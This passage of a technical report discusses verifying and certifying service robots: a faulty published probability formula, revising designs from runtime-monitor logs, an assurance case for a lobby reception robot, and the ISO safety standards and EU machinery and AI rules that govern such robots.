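Two details show that such formulas need checking themselves. The published formula for an undetected snag is

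(100ab + 98a − 99) / (88a − 100)

where a is the probability that the robot detects a possible snag and b the probability that it keeps monitoring without responding. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, this gives about −1.6, which cannot be a probability. (The researchers normalised the formula before plotting it.) A program that only compared the result with the limit of 0.5 would let the robot continue, so it should treat any value outside the range from 0 to 1 as a failed check.

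The other problem is that the published model can meet the requirement that dressing succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9 however often the robot aborts. After an abort, the robot returns to its home position and starts again, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1 as long as each attempt has some chance of success. The requirement should apply to a single attempt.

### From logged violations to a revised design

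A logged violation can have several causes, and each requires a different correction.

| Cause | Example | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong | The arm unfolds while the robot drives | The program |
| The requirement is wrong | A robot keeps its gripper closed on a sleeve | The formula |
| People do not behave as assumed | Meetings start while the robot is in the room | The assumption, then the proof |
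| A probability is out of date | Snags are more frequent than estimated | The model |
| The monitor is wrong | Messages arrive in the wrong order | The monitor |

Engineers can use stored logs to test a new requirement before it goes into service. They run the new monitor on last month's messages and count the alarms it would have raised. If there are forty a day, staff will soon ignore them. The test works only if the log contains the signals the monitor needs, and it can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had behaved differently.

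Each revision also requires repeating the earlier checks. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that changing one requirement can create a conflict with another, and changing an assumption can invalidate a proof.

A log of violations records only behaviour that breaks a rule. If a robot interrupts phone calls while obeying its rule about speech, the log stays empty. Staff therefore need an easy way to report complaints, and somebody has to read those complaints alongside the log.

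Logging events that are not violations is also useful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call for monitors that detect how people adapt to a robot. In the earlier example of staff who gradually stopped making room, the log would record somebody in the robot's path ten times a day instead of two or three, and engineers would notice the increase within days. Failures to detect a person are so much rarer that a pattern in them could take months to see.

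## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Before deploying a robot, its owner may have a model checker's results, a trial report, a safety certificate and a monitoring plan. These have no common unit, so they can't be added up. An *assurance case* arranges them into an argument that the robot is acceptable for a stated use and setting.

The case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it hits anyone". *Evidence* is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a list of measured braking distances. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. People often leave it out because it seems obvious, but it contains the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. For example, braking distances measured on dry tiles support the claim only for dry floors, and a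 lobby floor gets wet when visitors come in from the rain.

### A small case for a reception robot

Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to greet visitors, find out who they want to see and lead them to the lift. The company's main claim is that the robot is acceptable for this work in the ground-floor lobby, on weekdays from 8 to 6, while a receptionist is on duty. Each restriction reduces the evidence the company needs. Without the receptionist, for example, the company would have to show how visitors get help when the robot can't understand them.

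The main claim depends on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Proof | Tests | Monitoring | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot stops before it hits anyone | Calculated separation distance | Braking on wet and dry floors | Self-tests of the scanner | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
| 2. It never waits in front of the lift or the fire exit | Model checking of the program | Runs in the real lobby | Log of positions | Nobody pushes it there and leaves it |
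| 3. It serves at least 95% of visitors in every group | None | First attempts by real visitors | Share of visitors who give up | Later visitors resemble those in the trial |
| 4. If it fails, a person helps within two minutes | The program always calls for help | Staged failures | Time until somebody answers | The receptionist is free to come |
| 5. Visitors and staff accept its conduct | None | Observation and interviews | Complaints | Annoyed people tell somebody |

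The last column probably deserves most of a reviewer's time, because engineers can repeat a proof or a braking test but can't guarantee that the receptionist will stay at the desk through lunch. Even the first claim, which has the strongest evidence, depends on how fast people walk.

Reviewers should also look for ways a claim could be false even if all its evidence is correct. Many mobile robots have a laser scanner near the floor that measures distances in one horizontal plane. It detects table legs and a visitor's shoes, but not the tabletop or an outstretched arm. A tall robot could therefore hit the arm even if the scanner works and the separation distance is correct. The company could add a camera, keep the robot away from the seating area, or accept the risk and record who accepted it.

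An assurance case can also become a justification for a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. One precaution is to ask somebody outside the project to argue against deployment.

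Even if a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all of them are true may be as low as 75 percent. For claim 3, the company needs 59 visitors from a group without a failure, or 93 with one failure, to show with 95 percent confidence that the robot serves more than 95 percent of that group. If one visitor in fifty uses a wheelchair, it would take about 3,000 visitors to include 59 wheelchair users, so it makes more sense to invite wheelchair users to a trial.

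Some claims need stronger evidence than others. If there is a serious gap in claim 1, the robot should not move among visitors. A gap in claim 3 or 5 would delay somebody by a few minutes, and the company would find it through monitoring, so it could reasonably start by running the robot only in the mornings for a month. It should set limits beforehand, such as withdrawing the robot if more than one visitor in ten gives up, and name the person who can decide to withdraw it.

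### Which safety standard applies

Much of the evidence for claim 1 comes from compliance with safety standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law but that the market enforces them, because customers and regulators ask for certification. The European Union also provides a legal incentive. Under its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine that complies with an officially listed standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

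| Standard | Status | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published in February 2025 | Safe design of industrial robots, for manufacturers | Places open to the public |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Published in 2025 | Safe installation for a particular task and site, for integrators | Places open to the public |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Its content is now part of ISO 10218 | Safe distances, or limits on the force of contact, where people and robots share a space | Robots outside industry |
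| ISO 13482:2014 | Revision at final-draft stage in June 2026 | Safe design of service robots, including physical contact | Industrial and medical uses |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026, expected in 2028 | Safe design of industrial mobile robots that have to keep their balance | Workplaces with free public access |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes service robots, among other applications (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). The reception robot therefore needs ISO 13482. The revised edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use and, according to ISO, adds information on functional safety, which means the reliability of functions that protect people.

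Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the material on collaborative robots previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. ANSI still sells ISO/TS 15066 in a package with the new standards, *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*, so a buyer should ask which edition a supplier's certificate refers to.

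Robots that fall over without power have no standard of their own yet, although ISO describes them as already in use. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Work on the new standard began in May 2025 and is scheduled to take 36 months, which Franklin calls fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. A separate second part will cover installation.

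Even the finished standard will not cover a two-legged robot at a reception desk, because ISO limits the draft to workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. For other settings, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. An ordinary delivery robot may also come under a different standard if the company opens a café on an office floor that was closed to the public. ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, which has requirements common to industrial and service robots and could reduce this problem.

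All these standards are mainly about injury. ISO 13482 comes closest to covering the robot program, because the 2014 edition includes hazards from a robot's incorrect decisions. But it covers only decisions that could hurt someone, so a robot that leads every visitor to the wrong lift could still comply. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides from the standards body ASTM, lists emotional influence and contact with untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most also concentrate on physical safety, with less work on standards and on social and ethical questions.

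### What a performance level certifies

The scanner, a safety controller and the brakes together perform a *safety function*, which stops the reception robot when somebody comes too close. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, grades such functions from a to e by their average rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table assumes that the robot runs for 2,000 hours a year.

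| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure at the highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 50 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 167 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 500 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 years |

A failure is dangerous if it would stop the safety function from working when somebody needs it, for example if a relay sticks and can't cut the power to the motors. Such a failure causes an injury only if somebody is in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required performance level d. At the highest failure rate that level allows, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about two dangerous failures a year.

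No trial could establish such rates, because showing that a function meets level d would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on how often each component fails. They also use two independent channels, so that one fault does not disable the function, and self-tests that find the first fault before a second occurs.

The calculation covers random hardware failures. Programming errors have no comparable failure rate, because software does not wear out, so ISO 13849-1 instead prescribes how engineers should specify, review and test the safety function's software.

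The certificate does not cover the robot program. The certifier assumes that the program may request any movement at any time and checks that the robot still stops, so the company can change the greeting without a new certificate. For the same reason, the certificate is evidence for claim 1 in the assurance case but not for the other four. For example, if the function stops the robot in front of the fire exit, it has worked as certified, but claim 2 is false.

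### A separate safety function or a verified program

A separate safety function appeals to certifiers because, like a verified layer around a learned policy, it works whatever the program does. Engineers also know how often its parts fail. The case for a separate safety function gets stronger as programs get harder to predict. Mint contrasts traditional industrial robots, which follow fixed rules, with humanoids whose AI works on statistical likelihoods, and concludes that humanoids need several layers of safeguards before they can work next to people.

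The robot's design can provide one of these layers. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot builds wheeled robots with arms for hospitals and factories, told Mint that the robots move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. A 100-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of 50 joules at 1 m/s and 12.5 joules at 0.5 m/s, regardless of its program.

Researchers who want to verify the program itself can reply that a safety function can prevent only the hazards it detects. It cannot detect whether somebody is ready to take a part from BERT 2, and stopping the robot doesn't help, because a robot that holds on too long can pull the person off balance. A program that keeps driving the robot at people will also trigger constant stops, and staff who get tired of restarting it may disable the safety function.

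Certifiers can point out that two models of the same Care-O-bot gave different results, and that a supplier may replace the program next month, perhaps with a learned policy that nobody can read.

Engineers should choose between the two approaches for each hazard, because neither suits every one. If a device that measures only distance, speed and force can prevent the harm, a separate safety function is the better choice. If preventing the harm depends on what a person is doing or wants, engineers should put the relevant decision in a small part of the program that they can verify and then leave unchanged, while the rest of the program can still change. For a handover, this part could be a routine that keeps the gripper closed until the person has pulled on the part being handed over. The routine would still need trials, because a robot can miss a gentle pull, as BERT 2 sometimes did.

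### The legal position in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. Some older summaries give 14 January, the date in the version first published. An official correction, listed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, moved this and several other dates.

| Date | What applies |
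|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including some in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in many regulated products, and by this date equivalent rules for machinery |

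The manufacturer has to show that the robot meets the regulation's safety requirements before the robot can carry the CE mark. For most machines, the manufacturer makes this assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, so a manufacturer that uses such a network to detect people should settle the question early.

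Several requirements directly affect the robot program. An autonomous machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Emergency stops must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, so an app on an employee's phone does not meet the requirement.

The European Union regulates some of the social conduct of robots. Where relevant, self-evolving autonomous machines must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", in words and gestures, and communicate their planned actions to operators. Manufacturers must also take account of psychological stress from interacting with the machine. These rules go further than the ISO standards, but they are hard to enforce because the text contains no test of what is appropriate. The duty to communicate planned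 actions mentions only operators, which would not normally include a visitor at reception.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the same regulation, most of the AI Act will not apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) calls the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. Unless the Commission acts early, a new robot can therefore go on sale in 2027 under the Machinery Regulation without having to meet the added AI requirements.

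AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law also requires an outside assessment. The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A language model that only chats with visitors is therefore not a safety component, but a network that detects people in order to stop the robot is. For a model that plans arm movements, the answer arguably depends on whether a separate function would stop the arm in time. If it does, manufacturers have a legal reason to prefer the certifiers' approach.

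A robot can also be high-risk because of what the employer does with its data. The listed high-risk uses include AI in employment, according to the National Law Review. A delivery robot that only carries post does not fall under this use, but it probably would if it recorded how quickly each employee unloads it and managers used those records in appraisals.

The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess the risks to their staff, train them, and consult them about new technology, regardless of what mark the robot carries. A 2009 directive requires an inspection after installation if the equipment's safety depends on how it is installed, and again after events such as accidents or modifications. Member states implement both directives in national law. The directives protect workers, so the company's duties towards visitors come from other national rules.

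### When the software or the workplace changes

Responsibility can move from the manufacturer to the owner. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a *substantial modification* takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. The change can be physical or digital, but it has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
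3. The machine then needs either new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The third condition excludes most software changes, including some that matter a good deal to the people around the robot.

| Change | Who is mainly responsible | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends a planned update | The manufacturer | The proofs and simulation tests, then a short trial on site |
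| The company raises the speed, and the robot needs another scanner and new safety controls | The company, as the new manufacturer | Claim 1 and the whole legal assessment |
| The company mounts a heavy screen on top, and the robot needs ballast | The company, as the new manufacturer | Stability and braking |
| The company's contractor replaces the language model used for conversation | The company, usually without becoming the manufacturer | Success rates, for each group of visitors |
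| The landlord installs a glass wall | The employer | Whether the scanner detects glass, and the robot's map |

The glass wall is the easiest change to overlook, because installing it doesn't alter the robot. Laser light can pass through glass, so the robot may measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass instead. An assurance case helps here if it links each claim to its assumptions, because whoever approves the building work can look up the assumption that the scanner can detect the walls and see that claim 1 depends on it.

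Small changes can also have an effect together that none has alone. For example, one update might make the robot speak more slowly, another might make it wait longer for an answer, and a new carpet might muffle its voice. Each change is too minor to justify a new trial, but together they may lead many more visitors to give up. The company should therefore repeat the trial at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, as well as after any change that affects a claim.

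It can do this only if it knows what has changed. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to its software. The log of safety-software versions must cover five years, and autonomous machines must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. But both records exist only to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them. An employer who wants to find out why the robot stopped in a doorway should therefore have the purchase contract include access to its logs, advance notice of every update and the right to postpone one.
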